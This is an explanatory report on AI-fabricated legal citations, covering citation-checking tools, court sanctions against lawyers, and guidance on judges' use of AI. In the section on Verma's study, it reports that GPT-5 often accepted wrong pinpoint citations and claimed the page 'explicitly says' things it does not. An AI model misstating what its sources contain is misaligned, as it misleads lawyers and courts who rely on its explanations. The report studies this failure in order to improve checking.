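The agent also found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made without AI. One brief cited a case to volume 216 of a series instead of volume 276. Another misquoted an opinion's phrase "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad". These mistakes suggest that checkers would be useful even if nobody drafted with AI.

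### Can a model tell whether a case supports the point?

Missing page numbers can't fully explain the poor pinpoint scores. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the statement in the brief or opinion. The study compared fourteen set-ups of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs.

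When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected this 93% to 100% of the time. When the replacement was another case cited in the same opinion, and so probably on a related subject, they detected it 74% to 93% of the time. When only the page number changed, they detected 37% to 61% of the changes in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time on average, so in a few of the apparent misses, the new page may have supported the point.

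In one example, an opinion cited a securities case about Donald Trump's casinos for the rule that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the citation to point to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and said that the page "explicitly says" courts must consider the context, which it does not. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, it claimed that the page expressly stated something that was not there. A lawyer who read only the model's explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

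An ordinary text search would have caught many of these mistakes, without a better model. Most of the wrong-page examples included a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page. Instead of using a text search, Verma told the models to check the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. This raised recall by 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions, but every model also flagged more sound citations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of sound citations wrongly flagged rose from 12% to 36%.

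Models can score higher on an easier version of the question. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about decisions from New York's highest court. The models received entire decisions and had to classify each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. The best reached 97% accuracy. But the claims were AI-written, and a model could look for support anywhere in the decision instead of on one page.

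Demir and Canbaz also found that missing support is harder to detect than contradiction. A claim that a court "reversed" when it affirmed contradicts the text of the decision, but a claim that credits the court with a rule it never discussed contradicts nothing in the text. Accuracy fell most when the claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision did not cite. This is a problem in practice because real misrepresentations often involve missing support, as in *Jakes v. Youngblood*, where the misrepresented case never addressed the lawyer's point.

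### Models that can decline to answer

A checker would be more useful if it flagged uncertain answers. Demir, whose test offered models the option "none of these", also ran it on four "decision models". This type of model, introduced in September 2026, returns a probability for each option and writes no text.

When the correct holding was missing, Jev, the most cautious of these, still picked a wrong one in 30% of the passages, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best text-generating model. But Jev also gave no answer in 26% of the passages where the correct holding was available, compared with 4% for Gemini. This caution would create a lot of unnecessary work for a lawyer.

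Combining two models reduced wrong answers from 18.4% of all passages to 9.4%. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, and sent the rest to a person. Unnecessary referrals rose from 3.0% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers hardly changed. The second model added about 1% to the cost.

How much extra review is worthwhile depends on the harm from a wrong citation. Demir found that if one wrong citation is as bad as ten unnecessary reviews, the best policy for most pairs of models is to send more than half of the passages to a person. Wrong answers then fall to about 2% or less. The models saw only the passage that cited the case, not the case itself, so a checker that retrieves the opinion should be able to do better.

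### Why rare errors produce many false alarms

In the Princeton test, about one citation in four was wrong. Errors are much rarer in most real filings, so a much larger share of the software's flags will be false than in the test.

If GPT-5's scores applied to all 4,499 citations in the Princeton set, it would correctly flag about 934 of the 1,107 errors. With a precision of 40.8%, it would also wrongly flag about 1,356 of the 3,392 sound citations, or 40%. At these rates, if a court checked 1,000 citations of which 20 were wrong, GPT-5 would find 17 of the errors and raise about 390 false alarms, so only 4% of its flags would be right.

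The 40% rate is only an estimate because Liu and colleagues scored flagged pieces of text. An agent can flag a reference and its quotation separately, so one sound citation could produce two false alarms. Verma measured false alarms per citation, which suits this calculation better. The table applies both sets of results to the same 1,000 citations, using Verma's figures for briefs.

| Checker | Type of error | Errors found, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
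| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 agent, Princeton test | Mixed | 17 | About 390 | 4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Princeton test | Mixed | 13 | About 60 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, Verma's test | Wrong pinpoint | 16 | About 140 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Verma's test | Wrong pinpoint | 11 | About 50 | 17% |

Even the GPT-5 agent would save some work, since a person would review about 400 flags instead of 1,000 citations. But that person would dismiss more than 20 false alarms for each real error, and the agent would still miss three errors. The Claude systems raise far fewer false alarms but miss more errors. These tests did not include the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which would probably do better.

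A simple lookup avoids most of the false alarms because it doesn't interpret anything. It raises a false alarm only when a real case is missing from the database or the name comparison fails. Of the 27,949 different citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, CourtListener lacked 2,854, or about 10%. At that rate, a lookup would raise about 100 false alarms among the 980 sound citations.

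Most of the missing citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, such as "2004 WL 123456". Software can recognize these by their format and list them separately as impossible to check. Fewer than 50 real cases would then remain under "not found", and a fake citation to a printed series would be much easier to spot among them. A fake citation with an invented Westlaw number would still be hidden in the other list.

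Mistakes in extracting citations can also far outnumber the real errors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrected an earlier finding that 17% of the references in a group of AI research surveys were fabricated. When the researchers read the references from the surveys' source files, the rate was about 0.14%. Nearly all the apparent fabrications had come from their own method of extracting and classifying the references.

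A court or law firm should therefore first look up every citation and compare the case names, then run a text search on the quotations. Having an AI read the holdings makes most sense for the few cases that an argument depends on, where a false alarm adds little work because someone should read those cases anyway.

Companies that sell checkers rarely publish the numbers needed for this kind of calculation. IT Brief Australia reports that BriefCatch tested its RealityCheck product on a brief from *Fletcher v. Experian*, a Fifth Circuit case. According to the company, the product found every faulty authority that the court had identified, and seven more errors. But a test on one bad brief provides little evidence of how often the product flags good citations. Filevine's *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* is more open about the limits of such tests. It compares the tool's output with the fake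 citations that courts had named, and acknowledges that measuring how many errors the tool missed would take a fully labeled set of documents.

### Limits on access to case law

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free source has them all. CourtListener had nearly ten million citations when the lookup service began, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024), and has almost twice as many now. The federal courts' electronic system charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search.

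Westlaw numbers are especially hard to check without a subscription. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* describes a party who uses free sources to find one fake case in an opponent's filing. The party then has good reason to suspect the Westlaw citations too, but can't tell which are real or decide which are worth paying to read. The article argues that Westlaw and Lexis should give everyone a way to verify their numbers.

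AI agents varied in how well they handled the 132 correct citations in the Princeton test set that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. The better agents looked for other evidence. When GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* by its Westlaw number, it searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the same case and number. Claude Code often searched for the text of the opinion instead, which can confirm that the case exists but not that the number is correct.

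A free checker may also be able to confirm that a quotation is accurate but not that the cited page number is right, because the official numbering often comes from commercial publishers' editions and many free copies of opinions leave it out. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a later court has overturned a case. Hicks reports that Free Law Project is building a free citator to do this, with help from more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

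The free tools are also harder for non-specialists to use. CourtListener's public lookup page checks one citation at a time, and if someone pastes in a paragraph, it looks up only the first citation. Checking an entire brief at once requires the version for software developers or a product built on it. An unrepresented litigant can look up citations one by one, but needs to know that the page exists.

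In Canada, CanLII offers free access to decisions from every jurisdiction, and an Ontario tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that CanLII does not allow automated access by AI agents. An open-source checker therefore can't run that search for a litigant.

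### Checking documents when they are filed

The most efficient time for an automated check is when someone submits a document, before an opponent or clerk has spent time on it. No court appears to have announced that it checks citations at that point, but courts do use software for other checks on incoming documents. Texas courts use it to confirm that electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation*. Liu and colleagues mention a project by Stanford and Los Angeles County that screens default judgment requests for defects, and suggest that courts explore similar screening for citations.

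Companies already sell tools for checking citations. eCourtDate's *AI Detection* advertises a service for courts that checks whether cited authorities exist and support the claims in a filing, and passes anything suspicious to a person. BriefCatch said it was offering RealityCheck to its federal and state court clients. Neither statement shows that any court routinely screens filings this way.

*Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, in the National Law Review, proposes a stricter rule. Lawyers would have to attach a copy of every case they cite, and the filing system would reject any document with a citation that lacked a matching copy. This would force many filers to look for their cases, and it would give the opponent and the court free copies of decisions otherwise behind a paywall. But it would not stop someone from attaching a fake opinion, as the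 lawyers in *Mata* did. It could also be hard on unrepresented litigants, if it applied to them, because they might know of a real case but be unable to download it.

Automatically rejecting filings based on a CourtListener lookup would be worse. With 10% of real citations missing from the database, a brief with 20 genuine citations would have about an 88% chance of containing at least one that the system could not find, assuming the gaps are random. Most honest filers would have their documents returned, and some might miss a deadline.

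A warning would be safer. The system could show the filer which citations it could not find and let them correct the document, supply a copy of the case or file anyway. The clerk would receive the same list. A filer citing a real but obscure case would lose a few minutes. Someone who did not know that AI can invent cases would find out before the other side had to respond.

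## Penalties and whether they deter

Judges have responded to filings with fabricated citations with anything from a short warning to a judgment against the signer's client. Rule 11 limits federal sanctions to what is needed to deter the signer and others in a similar position. A judge who thinks small fines have failed to deter can therefore justify a larger one, and several have done so.

### From a warning to the loss of a case

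The mildest response is a warning. In *Bauche v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), an entry in Charlotin's database, the US Tax Court told an unrepresented taxpayer that citing more non-existent cases could lead to sanctions. Nearly all the plain warnings in the database from the second half of May 2025 went to people without lawyers.

Lawyers are more likely to pay a fine. In April 2025, a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In *Mid Central Operating Engineers Health and Welfare Fund v. HoosierVac LLC*, a lawyer had cited an invented case in each of three briefs and said he did not know that AI could make up cases. A magistrate judge recommended a fine of $15,000, or $5,000 per brief, because earlier penalties had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent". The lawyer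 replied that the damage to his reputation had made any sanction moot. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana rejected that argument but set the fine at $6,000 because of the damage to his reputation and the steps he had taken to learn about AI.

An order to pay the opponent's legal fees can cost far more, since the amount depends on how long the opponent's lawyers spent on the problem. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, in which an Alabama federal court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in March 2026. He also had to file the ruling in every case he appeared in for the next twelve months. The court recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practice.

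Some judges order training instead of financial penalties. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent more errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

Other orders require lawyers to tell their clients what happened. The Indiana magistrate judge required the *HoosierVac* lawyer to give his client's chief executive a copy of the recommendation. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), which EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* discusses, a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three experienced lawyers over five false citations in two motions. She went much further, requiring them to send her order to their clients, their opponents and the judge in each of their pending cases.

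The judge in *Johnson* also removed the three lawyers from the case. In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi removed the lawyers on both sides of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. The court fined the two out-of-state lawyers who had drafted the filings $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from appearing before it for two years. Two local lawyers who had allowed their signatures on the filings without reading them paid $1,000 each. The court had already cancelled the March trial, and the clients now had 60 days to find new lawyers.

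A court can refer a lawyer to their licensing authority for investigation. In *Delano Crossing v. County of Wright* (2025), another of Charlotin's entries, Minnesota's tax court referred a county's lawyer to the state's professional responsibility board, but did not fine her, after she filed five AI-generated citations to non-existent decisions. A court can also suspend a lawyer from appearing before it, as happened to the prosecutor in *Payne v. State*. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties* (2026), according to UIC Law Library, a federal court in northern Alabama suspended a lawyer for three months and ordered him and his firm to pay more than $47,000 in fees.

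Finally, the client can lose the case. In February 2026 Judge Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, entered default judgment against a company accused of trademark infringement, so the company lost without any decision on whether it had infringed. A lawyer for another defendant had sent the company's lawyer a list of the false citations in his brief and asked him to withdraw it. The company's lawyer asked the court for nothing at that stage, and instead pressed the other lawyer to check a new draft. When Failla ordered him to explain himself, he attributed to *Mata* a sentence from an article about *Mata*. While waiting for the hearing, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another non-existent case.

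Judges in the Manhattan federal court weigh five factors before they end a case this way: whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, how much the misconduct harmed the other side, whether it formed a pattern, whether and when the lawyer corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. Failla found that all five supported a default judgment.

She relied on a Supreme Court rule that a party must bear the consequences of its lawyer's acts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the company could now sue its lawyer for malpractice. That remedy is weak, because the company would normally have to prove that its lost defense had some value. Collecting money from such a lawyer can also be hard. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, which appears to concern the same lawyer,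 reports that he gave the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use the "runaround" when they tried to collect their fees.

### *Ayinde v. Haringey*

The leading English decision arose from a housing claim by Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man in London. He had kidney disease and high blood pressure, and his doctors warned that homelessness put him at high risk of a stroke or heart attack. Haringey council decided he did not have priority for housing. He had a heart attack in July 2024. A county court judge quashed the council's decision the next month, but the council still did not house him, so he asked the High Court to intervene.

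A barrister who was still in training cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that a statute "requires" councils to provide temporary housing while they review a decision, although under the statute they "may" do so.

In February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the five cases. The barrister drafted a reply that called the problems "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. The solicitor at Haringey Law Centre, the charity representing Ayinde, approved it with minor changes. In *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each under a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay costs caused by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. The council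 received the money even though it had ignored so many court orders that Ritchie had barred it from defending the housing claim.

The case then went to a panel of two senior judges. Dame Victoria Sharp gave their joint judgment on it and on a second case, *Al-Haroun*, in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had put his client's AI-assisted research into a witness statement without checking it. The solicitor's and client's documents contained 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. One fake decision carried the name of the judge who was dealing with the application.

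Sharp said that a court can publicly criticize a lawyer who breaches these duties, make a costs order or a wasted costs order, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator, start contempt proceedings, or refer the matter to the police. Contempt can lead to two years in prison, but carelessness is not enough; the person must have known that the material was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true. A police referral is for the rare case of deliberate deception, which can amount to perverting the course of justice, a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Sharp added that public criticism alone will seldom be enough and that a referral to the regulator will usually be appropriate.

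The barrister denied using AI tools for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realizing what they were. In Sharp's view, the barrister had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and given untruthful evidence about it, and either would be contempt.

The court still decided not to start contempt proceedings. Some of the facts would have been hard to settle in such proceedings, which also could not have covered the people who had trained and supervised her. She was also very junior and had already faced public criticism and a referral. The court referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators, cleared the paralegal who had passed messages between them, and warned that its decision on contempt was not a precedent. It also referred the solicitor in *Al-Haroun*, who had sincerely believed his client's research.

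Sharp also wrote that managing partners of law firms, heads of chambers (the shared offices of self-employed barristers) and regulators must now take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understands and follows their duties when using AI. At future hearings of this kind, the court will ask whether those leaders have done so. Plenty of guidance already existed, but she thought the two cases showed that publishing it was not enough.

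The judgment does not say which measures would satisfy the court. A sensible minimum is the rule Haringey Law Centre adopted afterward, that its staff must check every citation a barrister supplies. The barrister's chambers disputed her claim that she had too little supervision, so a head of chambers would also be wise to record who checked a trainee's work.

### What makes a penalty heavier

How a lawyer behaves after false citations are discovered seems to matter at least as much as how many there are. In *Keaau*, the Hawaii case about one invented decision, the lawyer admitted the mistake and paid $100. The Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian* that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had been more forthcoming, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi noted in *Withers*. In August 2026 a Florida appeal court fined a lawyer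 and referred him to the state bar over at least 46 hallucinations, which Law360 Pulse reported under the headline *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

A court can also withdraw leniency it has already shown a lawyer. In *Ko v. Li*, Justice Myers ended contempt proceedings after the lawyer promised to take training and not to bill her client for the work. Charlotin records that the court reopened the proceedings when it emerged that she had not been fully honest.

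Repeated errors can lead to a harsher penalty, as the *Flycatcher* lawyer found. One of the drafters in *Withers* had used the same AI program for about six months and put errors into several filings. She apologized at a hearing on January 20, 2026, but in March she filed two more documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. The Mississippi judge said she could not increase the penalty for conduct in another court, but concluded that the apology had been insincere.

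Many lawyers play down the error by arguing that they described the law correctly and got only the citation wrong. Judges have little patience with this argument. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* called it "a stroke of pure luck" when real cases support the same point. Ayinde's barrister compared her citations to a mislabeled tin that contains the right product, and Sharp thought the comparison showed a worrying lack of insight. Blaming the AI tool seldom helps either. In *Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal* (2025), lawyers told a California federal court that LexisNexis had marketed its AI tool as free of hallucinated citations, but they still received a fine and a referral.

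A firm's AI policy can protect the firm and count against a lawyer who ignores it. The judge in *Johnson* took no action against the firm, which had warned its lawyers in 2023 and required them to get permission before using AI and to check the results. In *Withers*, the judge treated a partner's breach of her own firm's policy as evidence of bad faith.

Judges disagree about whether bad publicity should count towards a lawyer's punishment. The *HoosierVac* court reduced the fine partly because of the damage to the lawyer's reputation, and Justice Myers thought press coverage had already achieved much of what a contempt finding would. The judge in *Johnson* refused to give any credit for embarrassment in the media.

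Courts also differ widely in how they treat local counsel. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware order from November 2026. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules, but sanctioned only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. The local lawyers in *Withers* also took responsibility and reported themselves to the state bar, and one of them audited every filing on her side. The court still fined and removed them. The table compares those two cases with *Versant*, from Charlotin's database, and *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that UIC Law Library summarizes.

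| Case | Penalty for the other lawyers | Penalty for local counsel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Versant*, Florida, 2025 | $1,000 fine, training, shared liability for the opponent's fees | $500 fine, training, shared liability for the opponent's fees |
| *Couvrette*, Oregon, 2026 | More than $80,000 of the opponents' fees, plus a $15,500 sanction | More than $14,000 of the opponents' fees |
| *Withers*, Mississippi, 2026 | Fines of $2,500 and $3,500, two-year ban | $1,000 fine each, removal from the case |
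| Delaware order, 2026 | $3,000 sanctions | None |

Courts weigh harm to the client less consistently. Sharp listed the effect on the underlying case among the factors a court should consider, and the Utah court in *Garner* made the lawyers refund their client's fees for the defective petition. But the heaviest penalties often hurt the client. The company in *Flycatcher* lost its defense, and the court in *Couvrette* permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. A fee order, a refund or a suspension puts more of the burden on the lawyer.

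### Do the numbers show that fines have failed?

The Indiana magistrate judge thought that small fines had failed because lawyers kept making the same mistake. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* agreed, pointing to the many earlier cases. Bloomberg Law reported in December 2025 that Charlotin's database contained 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year. UIC Law Library found 367 American federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026.

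Since then Charlotin has recorded fewer new cases each quarter, while some penalties have become much heavier. The counts can't show whether small fines failed to deter during the earlier rise or whether larger ones caused the later fall.

The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings people draft with AI, how often those filings contain an error, and how often someone catches the error and a judge writes about it. Penalties are meant to reduce the error rate. Suppose the number of AI-drafted filings doubles in a year and the share of errors that end up in a published decision rises from 10% to 20%. If signers check no more carefully than before, recorded cases will quadruple. If recorded cases only triple, the error rate has fallen by a quarter.

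AI use and detection probably both grew in 2025. Opposing lawyers had a new reason to look for fabrications, because courts had begun to reimburse them. Bloomberg Law attributes the largest awards to lawyers realizing they could ask for the money. In one Illinois case, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the lawyers who found the fake citations. Awards like this can increase the number of recorded cases even while they make lawyers more careful.

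The fall in 2026 is just as hard to interpret, because better models invent fewer cases whether or not anyone fears a fine.

The magistrate judge also treated the *HoosierVac* lawyer's ignorance as evidence that earlier fines were too small. But a lawyer who has never heard that AI invents cases has probably not heard about the fines either, and tripling them would not have changed what he did. By 2026 judges had become less willing to believe claims of ignorance. One of the drafters in *Withers* said she did not know what a hallucinated case was, and the judge did not believe her.

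Penalties are more likely to influence lawyers who know the risk and skip the check. Even they may ignore a fine they don't expect to pay. If a lawyer puts the chance of discovery at 1 in 100, a $6,000 fine has an expected cost of $60, which is probably less than the cost of an hour spent looking up citations. A court could raise the expected cost to $600 by making the fine ten times larger or by catching ten times as many fabrications. Catching more fabrications seems better because it also keeps fake cases out of rulings, whereas a $60,000 fine could ruin the few lawyers who get caught.

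Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Law that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers pay attention. EDRM questions whether severe public sanctions like those in *Johnson* are the right answer, because they could damage careers and because responsible use of AI needs to be encouraged. A ruinous fine would attract publicity, but its effect would depend on who read about it.

### Who hears the warning

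To study which lawyers get caught, Pfefferkorn downloaded Charlotin's American cases in October 2025, kept the 114 that involved lawyers or paralegals, and looked up their firms. Of the 129 firms and government offices, half were solo practices and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defense in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, half of which involved ChatGPT.

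The 90% figure does not prove that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn notes that solo and small practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer made errors at the same rate. A fair comparison would need the number of court filings from firms of each size. Large firms may also catch more of their own errors before anyone else sees them.

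The figure does show where warnings need to go. A large firm can send every lawyer a memo about the latest sanction, and its leaders can insist on checks. A lawyer who practices alone has no managing partner, so a leadership duty like the one Sharp described would add little. The solo practitioner in *Withers* had no AI policy and no training on the subject. Pfefferkorn suggests that every court might have to make lawyers declare that they understand AI is unreliable, and every state bar might have to require training. She expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and cite fake cases anyway.

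The lawyers in *Johnson* worked at a large firm that had warned them repeatedly, and the partner in *Withers* had attended several courses that covered AI. Training can tell lawyers about the risk, but it doesn't give them time to check or ensure that anyone notices when they don't.

Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, including one whom courts criticized in four cases within 30 days. That doesn't necessarily mean a penalty failed to deter them, since a lawyer may have filed several bad documents before any judge noticed the first. The *Withers* drafter is a clearer example because she filed the Louisiana documents two months after her hearing, although by then she had only been threatened with a penalty.

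Pfefferkorn also left out 160 cases involving unrepresented litigants. Most of these people will probably never be in court again, so sanctioning one is unlikely to influence the next litigant.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could test whether penalties deter errors by randomly sampling filings from two similar courts, only one of which issued a heavy, well-publicized sanction, before and after that sanction. If errors fell more in the court that issued it, the sanction probably helped. Better AI models should affect both courts about equally, so the comparison would largely remove their influence.

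If 2% of filings contained a fabricated citation and a sanction halved that share, researchers would need about 2,300 filings from before the sanction and 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in one court. Adding the comparison court would multiply the total number of filings by four or five. At 20 citations per filing, each group of 2,300 would contain 46,000 citations, which CourtListener's lookup service could process in about 13 hours. People would then have to use Westlaw or Lexis to check the citations it lacks.

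A second study could test whether a penalty changes the behavior of the lawyer who receives it. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges give warnings where others impose large fines. Researchers could follow lawyers after a first offense and check their later filings in every court. If lawyers assigned to stricter judges made fewer errors, that would be good evidence that severity matters. The researchers could also ask a sample of solo lawyers whether they had heard of any sanction, which would show how much of the problem larger fines could address.

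## Guidance for judges who draft with AI

The rules behind the sanctions in *Withers* and *Flycatcher* apply to people who file documents, not to judges. But an invented case does more harm in a ruling than in a brief. "When judges do it, it becomes the law," Judge Scott Schlegel of a Louisiana appeals court said in the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*.

Court systems have mostly responded with guidance. They agree that judges are personally responsible for whatever they issue, but disagree about whether AI may help with legal research and reasoning, and whether the parties should know about its use.

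### How many American judges use AI

The best figures come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they sent a survey to 502 judges, chosen at random from 1,738 on the federal bankruptcy, trial and appeal courts. Only 112 replied (22.3%). Of these, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most common (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%).

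The 61.6% figure may be too high. When asked later what they used AI for, 51% of the judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 who had already reported using one of the tools. Going by the later answers, about half use AI.

The 390 judges who did not reply are a bigger source of uncertainty. The share for the whole sample would be 14% if none of them had used AI and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may have been keener to answer, and judges who feared criticism less keen. The survey is also a year old. *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026), a New York judge's guide for colleagues and litigators, reports that use has grown since then but gives no newer figure.

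Few judges reported using AI to write rulings. Of the 110 who answered the question about uses, 30% used it for legal research, but only two used it to draft orders, opinions or other case documents, and three to edit them. Five used it to inform decisions and two to make them.

Judges reported somewhat more use by their staff, and 39.8% said others in their chambers (the judge's office) did legal research with AI. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underestimate this use than overestimate it, and some admitted they did not know. One judge who used no AI tools received research findings from a spouse who did. Another described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake.

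### What judges may use AI for

Most guidance allows judges to use AI for summaries and administrative work but forbids them from letting it decide cases. Guidance differs mainly on legal research and analysis.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers judges, tribunal members and their staff. The October 2025 version lists summarizing, preparing presentations and handling emails as tasks for which AI may be useful. It does not ban using AI for research or legal analysis, but it calls AI tools "a poor way of conducting research to find new information you cannot verify", though they may remind judges of law they would recognize. It recommends against using AI for legal analysis because current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning".

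A committee set up by Ireland's chief justice issued similar guidelines in November 2025. Gazette.ie's *Guidelines set out AI 'red flags' for judges* (2025) quotes the advice that public AI tools may help with speeches and routine tasks but are "not recommended" for "core judicial work", which includes legal analysis and research that a judge cannot verify independently.

The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, published stricter guidelines on decisions in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria*, judges there must not use generative AI for judicial decision-making, but they can use court-approved tools for summaries, chronologies, proofreading and help with legal research. Victoria is therefore more open than England or Ireland to judges using AI for legal research.

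England and Victoria also give different kinds of reasons for keeping AI out of legal reasoning. The English guidance bases its objection on the quality of public chatbots in 2025, so the objection weakens as they improve. Victoria's rule is based on the judge's role. The law gives the power to decide to the judge, so the rule would still apply even if a model reasoned better than most judges.

England has since adopted that second reason too. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), issued on October 9, commits the judiciary to using AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". The statement is mainly for the senior judges and officials who choose and oversee AI tools, and leaves the October 2025 guidance in place. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*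 that the incoming Master of the Rolls, England's most senior civil judge, sees "potentially transformative implications for justice" in AI.

In interim principles first published in December 2023, Canada's Federal Court committed not to use AI in making judgments and orders without first consulting the public. The court also reminds judges and law clerks to verify any AI output they use. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, lets judges use AI to support their work but leaves them responsible for the final decision, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. The High Court of Kerala, in India, prohibits using AI for legal reasoning or decisions.

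### American guidance

The United States has no single set of rules for judges' use of AI. The best-known early guidelines are in *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), written by five judges and a professor of law and computer science. People often name the guidelines after their publisher, the Sedona Conference, but they express only the authors' views. They allow many uses, including summarizing briefs, drafting routine administrative orders, editing opinions and checking whether the parties have misstated the law.

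Dixon and colleagues also permit legal research if the tool "was trained on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities". But a model trained entirely on real cases can still invent one. It would be better to require a tool that searches a legal database and links each statement to its source.

Five of the six authors came closer to this in a longer handbook, published in August 2026. According to eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge's Guide to Generative AI and LLMs*, the handbook favors tools that must write from primary sources they have retrieved. It describes 19 uses, such as proofreading opinions and checking citations, with safeguards for each. The uses it classes as high-risk or inappropriate include deciding whether a witness is credible, weighing evidence, and looking up parties or facts outside the case record. It also warns against deploying AI agents without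 consulting the court's IT and security staff.

The federal courts sent interim guidance to all their judges and staff on July 31, 2025, but did not publish it. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described it that October in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked about errors in two judges' rulings. The guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI and recommends "extreme caution", especially on novel legal questions. It is also meant to leave room for experiments.

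Some of those experiments involve no legal judgment. People without lawyers brought 49% of appeals in the Ninth Circuit last year, often with handwritten papers, which the court uses AI to turn into readable text. The Ninth Circuit and two other federal appeals courts use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against procedural and technical requirements, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a Reuters story.

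In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeal court in Atlanta, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Sidle's *The Use of Generative A.I. Technology in Judicial Decision-Making* describes his argument that language models can help show what the public understands a word in a statute to mean. This use falls between research and reasoning. The chatbots supplied no cases for a clerk to look up, so checking their answers meant asking whether a model's training data is good evidence of ordinary meaning and whether rewording the question would have changed the result.

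| Guidance | Uses it allows | Uses it prohibits or discourages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| England and Wales, 2025 | Summaries, administrative work, reminders of familiar law | Research the judge cannot verify; legal analysis |
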